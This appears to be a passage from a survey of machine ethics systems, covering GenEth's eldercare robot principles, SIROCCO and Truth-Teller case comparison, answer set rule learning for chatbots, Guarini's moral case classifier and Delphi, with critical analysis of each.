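| Comparison | Differentials | Clause satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Warn over notify | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) | Tolerance |
| Notify over seek task | (0, 1, 2, −2, 0, −2, 0) | Harm |
| Seek task over charge | (0, −2, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0) | Benefit |
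| Charge over engage | (0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | Tolerance |
| Engage over remind | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | Tolerance and commitment |

Warning and notifying do equally well on harm, but warning intrudes less on the patient's autonomy, so the robot warns. GenEth's principles do not always define a consistent ranking, but this one does here. For each of the 15 possible pairs of actions, the test returns true in one direction only, and the results form a single order. The robot will therefore warn the patient whatever order the actions are in when the program starts sorting them.

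*Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) shows a matrix that appears to come from an earlier moment in the same story. Reminding scores +1 on commitments and the other five actions score −1, as expected when a reminder is due. This two-point lead satisfies the commitment clause against every other action, and no reverse comparison satisfies any clause, so the robot reminds the patient. Once the patient has refused, reminding falls to last place.

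Under the harm clause, a one-point improvement on harm can outweigh any loss of autonomy. MedEthEx, by contrast, required a doctor to accept a fully autonomous refusal even when it would probably kill the patient. The harm clause seems acceptable for a robot that can only warn and notify, because the patient remains free to refuse, but it would be dangerous in a robot that could give injections.

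### Tracing a choice back to its cases

Because GenEth links each clause to its training cases, a system can support a choice with a precedent. Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, give a medication principle small enough to show this in full. Notifying an overseer is preferable to not notifying if at least one of these conditions holds:

- harm at least 1;
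- benefit at least 3;
- harm at least −1, benefit at least −3 and autonomy at least −1.

In one training case, a patient refuses a drug and will come to some harm without it. Notifying scores +1 on harm and −1 on autonomy, and not notifying scores the reverse. The ethicist judged that notifying was better, so the scores for not notifying are subtracted from those for notifying, which gives differentials of 2 for harm and −2 for autonomy. These satisfy only the first of the three conditions. If a robot later notifies an overseer about a similar refusal, it can give the first condition as its reason ("not notifying would have allowed harm") and cite this case as a precedent. Anderson and Anderson call this justification by analogy.

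In 2018, the eldercare robot could not yet explain why it took an action, according to Liao and colleagues, because the links from perceptions to scores, and from clauses to cases, were only implicit in its software. Nobody had connected GenEth's record of clauses and cases to the robot's decisions.

Liao and colleagues supplied part of what was missing by using formal argumentation, a branch of logic in which arguments attack one another. Each action that satisfies at least one duty gets an argument for performing it. If another of these actions is preferable under some clause, that comparison attacks the argument. After the refusal, there are arguments for charging, warning, notifying and seeking tasks, but only the argument for warning is unattacked. The explanation for not charging is that reducing harm by one degree, even while violating autonomy by one degree, is preferable to improving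 readiness by one degree. Charging and warning do equally badly on good to the patient, so the explanation leaves that duty out.

From this, a patient can learn which duty prevailed but not why it should have. Citing the training case would help explain why, but Liao and colleagues left linking clauses to cases for future work. They would also need a way to choose between precedents. Two of the ten clauses, the harm clause and a similar one with slightly different bounds, rank warning above charging. Each may rest on different cases, so an explanation that cites only one of them would be accurate but incomplete.

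### What the demonstrations covered

The 2010 Nao robot could find a patient, walk over with the medication, talk to the patient and email the overseer. Anderson and Anderson believed it was the first robot to use an ethical principle to determine its actions. Dennis and Fisher describe the later system choosing among the six actions in scenarios on a Nao simulator. Anderson and colleagues then reported using it on a physical robot too.

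These demonstrations show that a robot can run the whole loop, from sensors to action, but they are weaker evidence that it behaves well. Neither *Robot Be Good* nor the account by Liao and colleagues gives figures on how often the robot misreads a situation, how often its scores match an ethicist's, or whether patients take their medication more reliably. Anderson and Anderson compared the answers from GenEth's principles with ethicists' answers, but they used written questions, which don't test the robot's perception.

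Companion robots for older people have since begun to use language models. Berlinger (2026) describes ElliQ, an Intuition Robotics robot for socially isolated people who live alone, which communicates through speech, light and movement. A language model could make a robot like Nao better at recognising a refusal in ordinary speech, but the robot would still need a way to convert that refusal into duty values.

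### A fixed principle and a fallible scorer

The principle is learned while the designers are writing the software, and then stays fixed. If the robot notifies an overseer when it should have waited, it will do so again in the same situation unless someone has installed a revised principle. Some later agents revise their principles during use.

A fixed principle lets people check the robot's behaviour in advance. The robot's ten true-or-false perceptions have 1,024 combinations, some of which are impossible. The designers could list the robot's choice for each possible combination and ask an ethicist to review the list. With so few combinations, the list could even replace the principle, though it wouldn't include reasons for the choices.

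Dennis and Fisher want thorough checks of this kind. They point out that even the small 2016 eldercare study divided the possible comparisons into 13 regions. Programmers could make mistakes implementing such rules, and the rules could fail to reflect people's values.

Checking the principle cannot reveal errors in the scores. If the decision tree had wrongly scored warning and notifying −1 on harm, the same as the other four actions, seeking tasks would beat warning under the same principle, because the differentials (0, −1, 0, 2, 0, 1, 0) satisfy the benefit clause. Seeking tasks would also beat every other action, so the robot would go back to its waiting position even though the patient had just refused a needed drug.

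The later robot's tree also receives little information, only ten truth values. If refusing a mild painkiller and refusing a heart drug produce the same ten values, the robot treats them the same way. With EthEl, the overseer entered how much harm a missed dose could do and how quickly.

The perceptions can also contradict each other. Liao and colleagues consider a faulty battery that registers as both low and fully charged. The existing robot treats every perception as true and cannot detect the conflict. Liao and colleagues add rules under which a low reading always excludes a full charge, but a full reading excludes a low battery only if the battery is working normally. Since another perception indicates a fault, the rules keep "low battery" and discard "fully charged".

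With that correction, charging scores 2 on readiness instead of 1, and warning the patient still comes first. But the corrected scores also reveal a gap in the principle. Compared with seeking tasks, charging now has differentials of (0, 3, 0, −2, 0, 0, 0), which exactly meet the bounds of the charging clause. The reverse comparison, (0, −3, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0), satisfies the benefit clause. Liao and colleagues treat this as a tie. If these were the two best actions, the robot would therefore have no ethical reason to charge a low battery before going to wait for a task.

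Dennis and Fisher found that the systems they surveyed either used very simple methods to turn evidence into ethical features or relied on someone to supply the features. They call this problem particularly under-explored. It is hard partly because the features differ so much. Readiness depends mostly on the battery's charge, which a robot can measure, but "good to the patient" is far more abstract. Dennis and Fisher propose a separate reasoning component for each feature, with the results sent to an "ethical arbiter" that makes the choice. Engineers could then test the component that estimates harm separately from the principle, though they would still need to decide what counts as harm.

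## Professional codes: giving abstract rules content from past cases

Professional codes of ethics, like a robot's duties, use terms that someone has to interpret. An American engineer must hold public safety paramount, but that rule does not settle whether a small crack in a client's retaining wall counts as a matter of public safety. Such terms have open texture, meaning that their definitions do not determine how they apply to new situations.

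Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, take examples from a company's customer-service code. Employees may share a customer's details only on a "need-to-know" basis, and their letters must be easy to understand, professional and accurate. These rules are uncontroversial, but they give a manager little help in judging a particular letter. Dyoub and colleagues argue that experts cannot write intermediate rules in advance for every situation a code might cover.

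Past decisions can supply some of the content that abstract rules lack. A program can store these decisions as a growing list of a term's applications, which defines the term extensionally, or it can learn a general rule from them.

### What a board's decisions add to its code

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) created its Board of Ethical Review in 1954 to give opinions on how the engineers' code applies to specific circumstances. The board has seven members and has published more than 650 opinions.

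Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley, of the University of Pittsburgh, studied hundreds of opinions on professional ethics. They hypothesised that the explanations in these opinions define a code's principles extensionally over time, by showing which cases they cover, and called this operationalising the principles (McLaren and Ashley, 2000). Suppose a board finds that an engineer failed to protect the public because she knew of a defect, told only her client, and did nothing when he ignored her. The finding gives the code's readers another example of what breaches the principle, without changing the code's wording.

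McLaren and Ashley built a program called SIROCCO to use such explanations. A person first rewrites each case in a restricted formal language, as a timeline of who did what. The order matters because signing a drawing before discovering a flaw is very different from signing it afterward. For decided cases, the program also stores links between the provisions the board applied and the facts it applied them to.

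The user enters a timeline of the new problem. SIROCCO searches for past cases with similar events and uses the stored links to find provisions that may be relevant. It then lists the cases and provisions but does not judge whether the engineer acted ethically.

McLaren and Ashley tested whether the links helped by comparing SIROCCO with approaches that did not use them. SIROCCO predicted the relevant principles and past cases more accurately. This supports their hypothesis, because the links could have improved the predictions only if boards' explanations had a lasting connection to particular kinds of facts. The test is modest, though, since people can agree that a provision is relevant and still disagree about whether the engineer violated it.

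McLaren's 2006 article *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* gives two reasons why a program would struggle to give verdicts. Ethical reasoning relies on abstract principles that are hard to apply by formal deduction, and philosophers have never agreed on which ethical theory is best. A program that gave verdicts would have to adopt some theory, or treat a phrase like "public safety" as if its meaning were fixed. SIROCCO leaves the choice of theory and the interpretation of such phrases to its user.

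### Comparing cases without choosing between them

Once a user has found a precedent, they still have to work out how closely it resembles the new case. McLaren and Ashley's earlier program, Truth-Teller, made this kind of comparison between pairs of dilemmas about telling the truth. *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) describes Victor, a young lawyer whose client needs a complex transaction of a kind Victor has never handled, and who must decide whether to admit his inexperience. It also describes Terry, a Little League coach who discovers that the team's star player is three months too old and can either report the player or keep quiet.

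The program receives each dilemma as a set of possible actions, with reasons for each. It sorts the reasons under four headings: fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm. It matches the client's right to know about Victor's inexperience with the other teams' interest in having the rules enforced, because both come under fairness. It ranks one reason above another if more critical consequences depend on it, or if it is ahead on at least one of four qualities (trust, duty, altruism and support from a principle) and behind on none.

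By this test, fairness is a stronger reason in Victor's case, because a client places special trust in a lawyer. But Terry would also set children an example of honesty, and all his reasons for telling the truth are unselfish, while Victor's include winning goodwill for himself. Truth-Teller prints both arguments without choosing between them.

Five professional ethicists graded 20 of the program's comparisons and two that people had written, without knowing which were which. The table gives the average scores out of 10.

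| Quality | Truth-Teller | Human writers |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonableness | 6.3 | 8.2 |
| Completeness | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Sensitivity to context | 6.1 | 7.8 |

Two of the program's texts beat one of the human texts on all three qualities. McLaren and Ashley acknowledge that two human texts are too few for a proper comparison, and the program and the people did not compare the same pairs of cases. Several of the ethicists also complained that the program's texts included no "what if" questions. This is a serious gap for deriving principles from cases, because changing one fact at a time is a good way to find out which facts matter.

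### Language models as case readers

People had to translate cases into SIROCCO's formal language, which is a lot of work for hundreds of opinions. Language models can now do much of the translation. *ProEthica* (Rauch and Weber, 2026) extends McLaren's approach in a tool for professional ethics committees. Its worked example is the engineering board's Case 24-2, about the use of AI in engineering practice.

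A language model goes through the text in three passes, and a person reviews the results of each:

- The first pass extracts the people's roles, the state of affairs and the available resources. One state is that the engineer lacks competence in AI.
- The second extracts norms and capabilities, such as the principle of holding public safety paramount, the obligation to verify AI-generated designs, and the engineer's ability to hire a specialist.
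- The third builds the timeline. The client requests an AI design, and the engineer uses AI without verifying the results. This pass also adds causal links, including one from the engineer's lack of competence to the violation of an obligation.

A formal vocabulary, or ontology, defines each kind of item so that the model uses the terms consistently. ProEthica then identifies conflicts, such as between delivering on time and validating the design, and lists options the engineer did not take, such as declining the project. It also compares the case with 23 similar precedents.

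Case 24-2 is a fairly easy test of the extraction because its text includes the board's analysis and conclusions, so the model can pick up a principle the board has already named. A committee looking at a new complaint would have only the facts, and the model would have to work out which norms they involve.

*A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation* (Rauch, 2026), the dissertation on the project, reports two studies. In the first, searching the structured cases found more of the precedents that boards had cited than comparing text embeddings did. Text embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. This result fits McLaren and Ashley's earlier finding that recording a case's structure improved retrieval. But citations are an imperfect standard, because a program gets no credit for finding a relevant precedent that the board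 overlooked. In the second study, evaluators with engineering training judged each of ProEthica's five views of a case helpful.

### From labelled answers to a rule

A customer-service chatbot has to reply within seconds, so there is no time for a person to read a list of precedents and decide. Dyoub and colleagues turn the cases into rules instead. They first presented the method as a way for managers to monitor employees and then applied it to chatbots.

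They write the rules in answer set programming, a logic language in which a conclusion can depend on the absence of information. Its rules have the form

H ← A₁, …, Aₘ, not Aₘ₊₁, …, not Aₙ

This means that H holds if A₁ to Aₘ hold and the program can safely assume that Aₘ₊₁ to Aₙ are false. For example, one rule makes it unethical to give one client information about another without authorisation. If the program has no record of an authorisation, it infers that the disclosure is unethical. It withdraws that conclusion if someone then adds an authorisation, whereas in classical logic adding a fact never removes a conclusion. Dyoub and colleagues chose this language because ethical rules usually allow exceptions.

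They learn the rules with inductive logic programming, as GenEth does. In their main example, a customer asks about a product and the employee remarks that it is environmentally friendly, which is irrelevant in the situation. The verdict is that this answer is unethical because it uses a sensitive slogan to attract the customer and so violates honesty. The other four answers in the training data are placeholders with no wording.

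| Answer | Sensitive slogan | Relevant | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Environmentally friendly" | Yes | No | Unethical |
| xxx | Yes | No | Unethical |
| yyy | Yes | No | Unethical |
| zzz | No | Yes | Not unethical |
| eee | No | Yes | Not unethical |

The learning program, XHAIL, works in three steps. It first lists the conclusions that its rules must produce, which here are that the first three answers are unethical. For each one, it then writes the most specific rule it can, using every fact about the answer that the designers have allowed as a condition. Finally, it puts variables in place of the names and deletes as many conditions as it can while still classifying all the examples correctly. Dyoub and colleagues report this result:

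unethical(V) ← sensitiveSlogan(V), not relevant(V), answer(V)

In words, an answer is unethical if it is a sensitive slogan and not relevant. The rule is sensible, but the five examples do not establish it. In those examples, the sensitive slogans and the irrelevant answers are the same answers, so either condition would be enough on its own. A search that deletes as many conditions as possible should have dropped one of them.

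An extra example would show why the rule needs both conditions. Suppose a customer asks whether a product is environmentally friendly, and the employee truthfully replies that it is. A rule against all sensitive slogans would forbid this reply, while the two-condition rule would allow it if the reply were encoded as relevant. But the encoding treats relevance as a property of the answer alone, and the program already records "environmentally friendly" as irrelevant. The designers would have to redefine relevance as a relation between an answer and a question.

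Dyoub and colleagues then added two more cases and obtained a rule for each. One is the rule about confidential information. As printed, it makes it unethical to tell clients about themselves, apparently because of a misplaced variable. The other makes it unethical to pass on damaging information about a competitor, even if the information is true. A fourth rule, which the designers wrote by hand, forbids incorrect answers.

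These rules assess one answer at a time, whereas GenEth's principles compare two actions. Suppose a customer asks about a rival's cheaper product, and the chatbot has information that the product's materials are substandard. Telling the customer would break the competitor rule, and praising the materials would break the rule against incorrect answers. The chatbot could decline to comment, but if the materials were dangerous, that might be the worst choice. Answer set programming makes it easy to add a safety exception, but a trainer would first have to notice that the rule needed one.

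The only measurements Dyoub and colleagues report for these experiments are run times. The final step of the search took 0.055 seconds for the first rule and 8.8 seconds for the three rules together. They expect XHAIL to perform poorly on large sets of examples, partly because it has to relearn from the whole set whenever a new case arrives.

### Revising the rule as exchanges arrive

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi switched to ILED for the chatbot in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (2019). ILED is a learner that revises its rules when a new case conflicts with them. A trainer enters customers' requests, the replies and a label for each reply. The table covers the first five of six exchanges.

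| Exchange | Facts about the answer | Label | What the program then treats as unethical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Presents a product as a healthy way to lose weight, without supporting evidence | Unethical | Every answer |
| 2 | Has supporting evidence | Not unethical | Answers without supporting evidence |
| 3 | Tells customers they will become fat without the product; exploits emotions and spreads a false belief | Unethical | No change |
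| 4 | Exploits emotions but does not spread a false belief | Not unethical | Answers without supporting evidence, and answers that spread a false belief |
| 5 | Does neither | Not unethical | No change |

After one exchange, ILED has the broadest possible rule, which would forbid the chatbot to answer at all. It also stores a specific version with all the relevant facts of the first case. When the second exchange shows that the broad rule covers too much, ILED adds a condition to it from the specific version. It can therefore correct the rule without learning everything again.

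The third row appears to contain a mistake. The trainer entered nothing about evidence in that exchange, so the rule learned from the first two exchanges does not cover it, and the program should have added a second rule then. If the program had treated the missing entry as a lack of evidence, it would have wrongly labeled the fourth answer unethical, since that answer's evidence entry is also missing. The two rules in place after the fourth exchange fit all the labels, including the label for the sixth answer, an unethical one with the same two features as the third.

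The fourth label causes a more important problem. Dyoub and colleagues hold that companies may appeal to customers' emotions, but that it is wrong to manipulate customers by provoking fear, rage or sadness. Their encoding uses one feature, "exploits emotions", for both. Once the trainer has accepted an answer with this feature, the program cannot forbid manipulation that involves no false belief. A salesman who frightened a customer with true but carefully selected facts would pass, as long as he had evidence for them. The trainer could separate the two by adding a feature such as "provokes fear in order to sell", but would then have to decide which answers it applied to.

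The terms "exploits emotions", "relevant" and "sensitive slogan" are still open-textured, but they are narrower than "honesty" and easier to judge. The program still depends on someone to apply them, and in the experiment the trainer entered all the facts. A working chatbot would have to derive those facts from ordinary sentences, and Dyoub and colleagues left testing in a real chat for future work.

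They prefer such facts to the Andersons' scores from −2 to +2 because they doubt that anyone can grade ethical duties so precisely. The worry is reasonable, but they wrongly describe MedEthEx as adding up weighted duties. True-or-false features avoid doubtful grades but lose differences of degree, so a mild exaggeration about a shampoo and a false claim about a heart drug could have identical descriptions.

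### When precedents disagree

The two approaches differ most when past decisions conflict. Suppose an ethics board reprimands one engineer for staying silent about a defect, and years later excuses another in what looks like the same situation. SIROCCO can retrieve both opinions, and its user can look for a difference between the cases or conclude that one decision was wrong. With a rule learner that must fit every label, such as GenEth or XHAIL, the trainer has to settle the conflict at once, perhaps before anyone understands it.

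The rule learner has the advantage of producing an explicit rule. Anyone can read "sensitive slogan and not relevant", think of a counterexample and enter it as a new case. A list of 650 opinions is harder to prove wrong, because its user can always decide that a precedent is not similar enough to count. Two users with the same problem also have less reason to reach the same answer when they work from the list.

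*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) proposes that ethicists approve by consensus any ethical rules a program generates. They would need to see more than the rules, because a sensible rule may rest on very few cases, as the one about slogans does. ILED already keeps the specific versions it built each rule from, so a reviewer could check a rule against the cases behind it. A company could give its chatbot the approved rules and keep those cases for the people who handle complaints.

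## Neural networks that judge cases without stating a principle

GenEth and XHAIL search for a short rule that fits every verdict they are given. Particularists doubt that such rules hold beyond the cases that produced them. Jonathan Dancy, the philosopher who has defended the most radical form of this view, suggested that an artificial neural network might instead learn from examples to tell right from wrong, without any moral rules. Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Canada, tested the idea on a small scale. The later system Delphi learned from 1.7 million judgements.

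### Reasons that change sides

Dancy's main argument relies on holism about reasons, the claim that a feature can count in favour of an action in one case and against it in another, or not count at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) uses the example of a funny remark. Its humour is a reason to make it at dinner with friends, but may be a reason to keep quiet at a funeral. If the remark would also offend someone, its humour may be no reason at all, rather than a reason that the offence outweighs.

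Dancy calls the opposite view atomism and attributes it to Ross, for whom a promise always gives some reason to keep it. GenEth has atomism built in, because its clauses contain only lower bounds. An ethicist could avoid this limit by splitting humour into "welcome humour" and "unwelcome humour", but new cases might keep forcing further splits. In Richard Holton's version of particularism, a principle explains each moral truth, but no finite set of principles explains them all. If Holton is right, a program that generates principles could go on adding clauses forever.

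Generalists, who think morality is best understood through principles, reply that a reason can count for an action in some cases and against it in others, and still follow a regular pattern. One such principle could be that humour favours a remark unless the remark would offend someone or the listeners are grieving. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes a similar reply, that killing an attacker to save one's own life shows only that the principle against killing needed an exception for self-defence. Kant's theory relies on principles as much as any, yet he arguably thought that someone's happiness counts in favour of an action when the action is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise doesn't count.

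Dancy answers that if holism is true, any principle that happened to fit all the cases would be a "cosmic accident". Generalists deny this. If goodness simply is pleasure without malice, for example, it is no accident that malicious pleasure doesn't count. So holism alone doesn't rule out a finite principle that could be extracted, though it removes one reason to expect a simple one.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith challenged particularists to explain how anyone could learn the difference between right and wrong without principles. Dancy answered by pointing to neural networks. A neural network adjusts its connections according to mathematical rules, none of which is a moral rule.

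### Jack and Jill

Guarini's network, the Moral Case Classifier, receives a case one phrase at a time. Each phrase is a list of numbers fed to eight input units, which send signals to 24 hidden units, which in turn send signals to a single output unit. After each phrase, the network copies the values of its hidden units to 24 context units. The context units act as a working memory by feeding those values back into the hidden units along with the next phrase. The target output is 1 for a permissible action and −1 for an impermissible one.

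In every case, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die. Most cases also include at least one of six motives or eight consequences. In simulations he published in 2013, Guarini used 59 cases for training and 267 for testing.

He tried two ways of training. In straight training, the target stays at zero until the network has received the whole case. In subcase training, the network also gets targets before the case is complete. Subcase training was always faster, and it sometimes worked where straight training failed. It also gives the network more information than Dancy's proposal strictly allows, because a target that changes partway through a case shows which phrase changed it.

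Guarini based some of the cases on Judith Thomson's 1971 article about abortion. Thomson imagines that you wake up connected to a famous violinist, who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. She argues that if you may disconnect yourself, abortion may also be permissible when a pregnancy results from rape, because in both situations someone has used force to make one life depend on another. Guarini trained the network to accept letting someone die in order to escape an imposed burden, but to reject killing someone for the same purpose. He took no position on abortion. He wanted to model a person who judges the two situations differently but can come to see them as similar.

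In the training set, four cases combined killing with freedom from an imposed burden, and four combined allowing to die with freedom from an imposed burden. The test set had 33 of each. The network classified all 33 killings as impermissible and all 33 cases of allowing to die as permissible. It also classified "Jack kills Jill" as impermissible, although Guarini had never directly trained it on a killing with no stated motive or consequence.

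### Contributions to a verdict

Guarini explains the network's behaviour with contributory principles, which he calls standards. As a contributory principle, "killing is wrong" means that killing counts against an action, though self-defence may outweigh it. If it were a total principle, it would mean that Jill did wrong if she killed Jack, whatever else is true. In the weak form that Guarini uses, a feature always counts in the same direction, but its strength can vary. Ross's prima facie duties are similar.

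To test whether freedom from a burden counts for or against permissibility, Guarini replaced the action with a dummy input that the network had never received ("Jill ___ Jack and freedom from imposed burden results"). The network classified this case as permissible. Since it classified killing alone as impermissible, he concluded that the two features count in opposite directions and that killing outweighs freedom from a burden when they occur together.

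Dancy objects to judging a feature in isolation. Breaking a promise may not count against you if you could not have kept it, and a test that removes everything else also removes the information about whether you could. Guarini responds by removing only the competing reasons and leaving in the conditions that allow a feature to count. He acknowledges that this works only if none of the competing reasons is also one of those conditions.

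A points scheme simpler than Guarini's theory reproduces the verdicts in the table below. Killing scores −4 and allowing to die scores 0. Revenge and money score −1 each, each kind of freedom scores +1, and self-defence, defending the innocent and saving many lives score +2 each. An action is permissible if its total is above zero.

| Case | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Kills to make money | Impermissible | −5 |
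| Allows to die out of revenge | Impermissible | −1 |
| Kills in self-defence and to defend the innocent; saves many innocent lives | Permissible | +2 |
| Allows to die; freedom from an imposed burden results | Permissible | +1 |
| Kills; freedom from an imposed burden results | Impermissible | −3 |
| Kills to escape an imposed burden; also avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of privacy | Impermissible | −1 |
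| Kills, with no motive or consequence given | Impermissible | −4 |
| Dummy action; freedom from an imposed burden results | Permissible | +1 |

These eight verdicts don't even require a feature's strength to vary, so they are a poor test of holism. A better test would include a feature that makes an act worse in some cases and better in others. Guarini suggests detailed planning, which makes a killing worse in a bank robbery but may make it less bad in a just war, where planning can stop the killing from getting out of hand. A network with hidden units can learn that kind of pattern if the training verdicts contain it. If they don't, any steady contributions found inside the network mostly reflect steady contributions in the trainer's verdicts.

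Guarini has a better argument against the most extreme holism, the view that "killing to escape a burden" contributes to the verdict as an indivisible whole. He treated the values of the network's 24 hidden units as coordinates, so that each case became a point in a 24-dimensional space. Along the direction in which the cases varied most, the permissible ones lay on one side and the impermissible ones on the other. Killing and revenge generally moved a case towards the impermissible side, while self-defence and freedom from a burden moved it the other way. Extreme holism does not explain why each of these features generally moved cases in a consistent direction.

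The sixth case in the table gave a less expected result. In Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, it lies closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, although the network classifies it as impermissible. Guarini measured closeness by Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how widely a group is spread in each direction. For a case x and a group with mean μ and covariance matrix S, the distance is

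D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Guarini's explanation is that the connections into the hidden units give more weight to the various freedoms, while the connections to the output give more weight to killing. But the result may depend on the measure. A widely spread group has a smaller Mahalanobis distance to an outside point than a compact group whose mean is equally far away, so the result might arise because the permissible cases are more varied. Guarini says he would accept a better measure if one were found.

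### Why changing a verdict is harder

A person who accepts disconnecting the violinist but rejects abortion after rape may notice how similar the situations are and change one of the verdicts. The classifier can't do this. Its hidden units encode the similarity, but the network has no mechanism for examining it, so the verdict stays the same until someone retrains the network.

Guarini therefore added a second network to find contrast cases, pairs of largely similar cases with different verdicts. For example, Jill kills Jack in one case and allows him to die in another, and both actions free her from an imposed burden. Such a pair shows where a revision may be needed, but not which verdict to change, or whether to change either. In *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, Guarini (2006) concluded that networks might manage non-trivial classification without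 principles but that reclassification was "more problematic".

The example of Jack and Jill shows why. One person could keep both verdicts on the grounds that killing is worse than allowing to die, while another could deny that this difference matters enough and change a verdict. Both must name a feature and take a view on how it counts. Guarini holds that treating similar cases differently is incoherent unless one can cite a morally relevant difference, and a contributory principle is an attempt to state such a difference. The classifier can respond to killing without representing "killing counts against an action" as a statement, but a person revising a verdict or seeking reflective equilibrium needs something like that statement.

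A particularist could reply that killing makes the difference in this pair, but that nothing follows about other pairs. Guarini answers with cases in which people are trapped in a cave because a large man is stuck in the only exit. In one version, they can escape only by killing him. In another, they have to wound him gravely, and in a third, they only have to ask him to make an effort. If saving the trapped people cancelled the wrongness of killing him, killing him would be as innocent as asking him to make an effort. Yet it would be perverse to argue that killing him is permissible because asking him is. The wounding case is a much better precedent, which suggests that killing still counts against the action even if saving the trapped people outweighs it.

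This is convincing about killing, but it doesn't refute Dancy, whose moderate view allows a feature to count for or against an act by default, though other features can reverse this. Guarini argues that some defaults of this kind are unavoidable, because a learner without any would have to store every case separately and could not judge a new one. The disagreement is then mostly about whether anyone can list the exceptions.

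Guarini calls a principle surveyable if it is short and simple enough for people to use in conscious reasoning. In a footnote to *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), Guarini accepts that the Andersons' medical program produced a surveyable principle, but in a very limited domain. Software could use much longer principles. Guarini estimates that the 200 million lines of code in the Debian operating system would fill about 1,000 volumes. A moral principle of that length might give correct verdicts, but nobody could read it to find out why an action was wrong.

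### Stored cases against generalisations

A program can also judge a new case by its similarity to old ones, storing either the old cases themselves or generalizations drawn from them. Blass and Forbus (2015), in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, compared the two approaches using an extension of an earlier program called MoralDM.

Blass and Forbus used eight dilemmas from a psychological study, arranged in four pairs that are easy to confuse. They took the answers of the majority of participants as correct. In one pair, a bomb in a restaurant is about to kill nine guests. In the first version, someone can throw the bomb onto the patio, where it will kill one guest. In the second, someone can throw a guest onto the bomb. Participants generally accepted throwing the bomb and rejected throwing the guest. Both answers fit the principle of double effect, which permits harm as a side effect of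 preventing greater harm but not as the means of preventing it.

Their program builds generalisations by merging similar cases. It replaces particular people and objects with abstract ones and records how often each fact occurs. If a bomb appears in one of four merged cases, that fact has a probability of 1/4. Later comparisons leave out facts whose probability is below a set cutoff, which removes incidental details and keeps the structure the cases share.

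For each of the eight dilemmas, Blass and Forbus trained the program on every subset of the other seven, which gives 127 training sets per dilemma and 1,016 in all. They compared four methods of finding a precedent:

- retrieval from generalisations only;
- retrieval from stored cases only;
- retrieval from both together;
- an exhaustive comparison with every stored case.

The exhaustive comparison always finds the best match, so it set the upper limit on performance, but it would be far too slow for a memory as large as a person's. Generalisations alone matched its performance exactly. With up to four training cases, the three retrieval methods did not differ significantly. With five to seven, generalisations did better than either stored cases or the mixture. With all seven, generalisations, the mixture and the exhaustive comparison were all perfect. The program had to search its memory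 again in 25% of trials with generalisations and 35% with stored cases.

These figures measure how often the program found a usable precedent. The program could not give a wrong answer, because a consistency check rejected any match that implied something false about the new case. If the check rejected every match, the program gave no answer.

Blass and Forbus point out that the program followed double effect without having it as an explicit rule, but they had given it a good deal of help. Hand-written rules determined whether each harm was a means or a side effect, and each training case stated the facts that justified its verdict, so the program had to find a shared pattern in reasons that people had already picked out. Its generalisations serve as what Blass and Forbus call "pseudo-rules", without the if-then form of a GenEth clause. They call the results preliminary because all eight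 dilemmas concern double effect.

### Delphi

Nobody could encode millions of everyday situations by hand. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) instead trained a language model, Delphi, on situations written in ordinary English. Their training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements. Delphi takes a short description of a situation and returns a verdict such as "it's rude", without stating a principle.

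Delphi gave the correct judgement on 92.8% of the examples from the collection that it had not seen. OpenAI's GPT-3, which had no such training, was correct on 60.2%. Delphi also handled some small changes of wording well. It judged that killing a bear was wrong, killing one to save a child was acceptable, and killing one to please a child was wrong. It also judged that throwing a ball was fine, throwing a metal ball was dangerous, and throwing a meatball was rude. A feature's effect on Delphi's verdict can depend heavily on the context, much as Dancy would expect.

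The 92.8% measures how often Delphi agreed with crowdsourced judgements of the same kind it learned from. It does not show that those judgements were right, or that Delphi would do as well on situations from other sources. Classifiers of this type can also fail when a few words change. For models trained on a dataset called Moral Stories, accuracy falls substantially when someone alters three to five words so that the correct verdict reverses. The comparison with GPT-3 is also out of date. Jiang and colleagues took GPT-3's low score as evidence that AI systems need explicit moral teaching, but general-purpose language models have improved greatly since 2021.

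Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi was prone to inconsistency and pervasive biases. They used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to probe its social biases, and worked to make it more resistant to them. A system that learns people's verdicts can learn their prejudices along with their norms. Unlike GenEth, Delphi has no clauses to inspect and correct, so its developers have to change the training data and test whether the problem has gone away, including in situations they have not thought of.

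Delphi's verdicts can still guide other systems. Jiang and colleagues describe later work by Ammanabrolu and colleagues, who used Delphi to steer learning agents towards social norms in interactive stories. In such a design, the level that selects behaviour receives judgements on particular actions rather than a principle like the one given to the eldercare robot.

Jiang and colleagues regarded Delphi as implementing half of Rawls's method, since it works upwards from people's judgements but has no theory to correct them. A 2025 journal version combined Delphi with symbolic reasoning, which added some of the explicit structure the original system lacked.

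### Whether there are principles to find

A network's ability to judge cases correctly without stating a principle is weak evidence that no principle exists. MedEthEx's dilemma has only 18 possible cases, and a network could learn the right answer to all of them even though a short rule also covers them. Generalists make a similar point about grammar, which may have rules even though a fluent speaker can hear at once that a sentence is ungrammatical.

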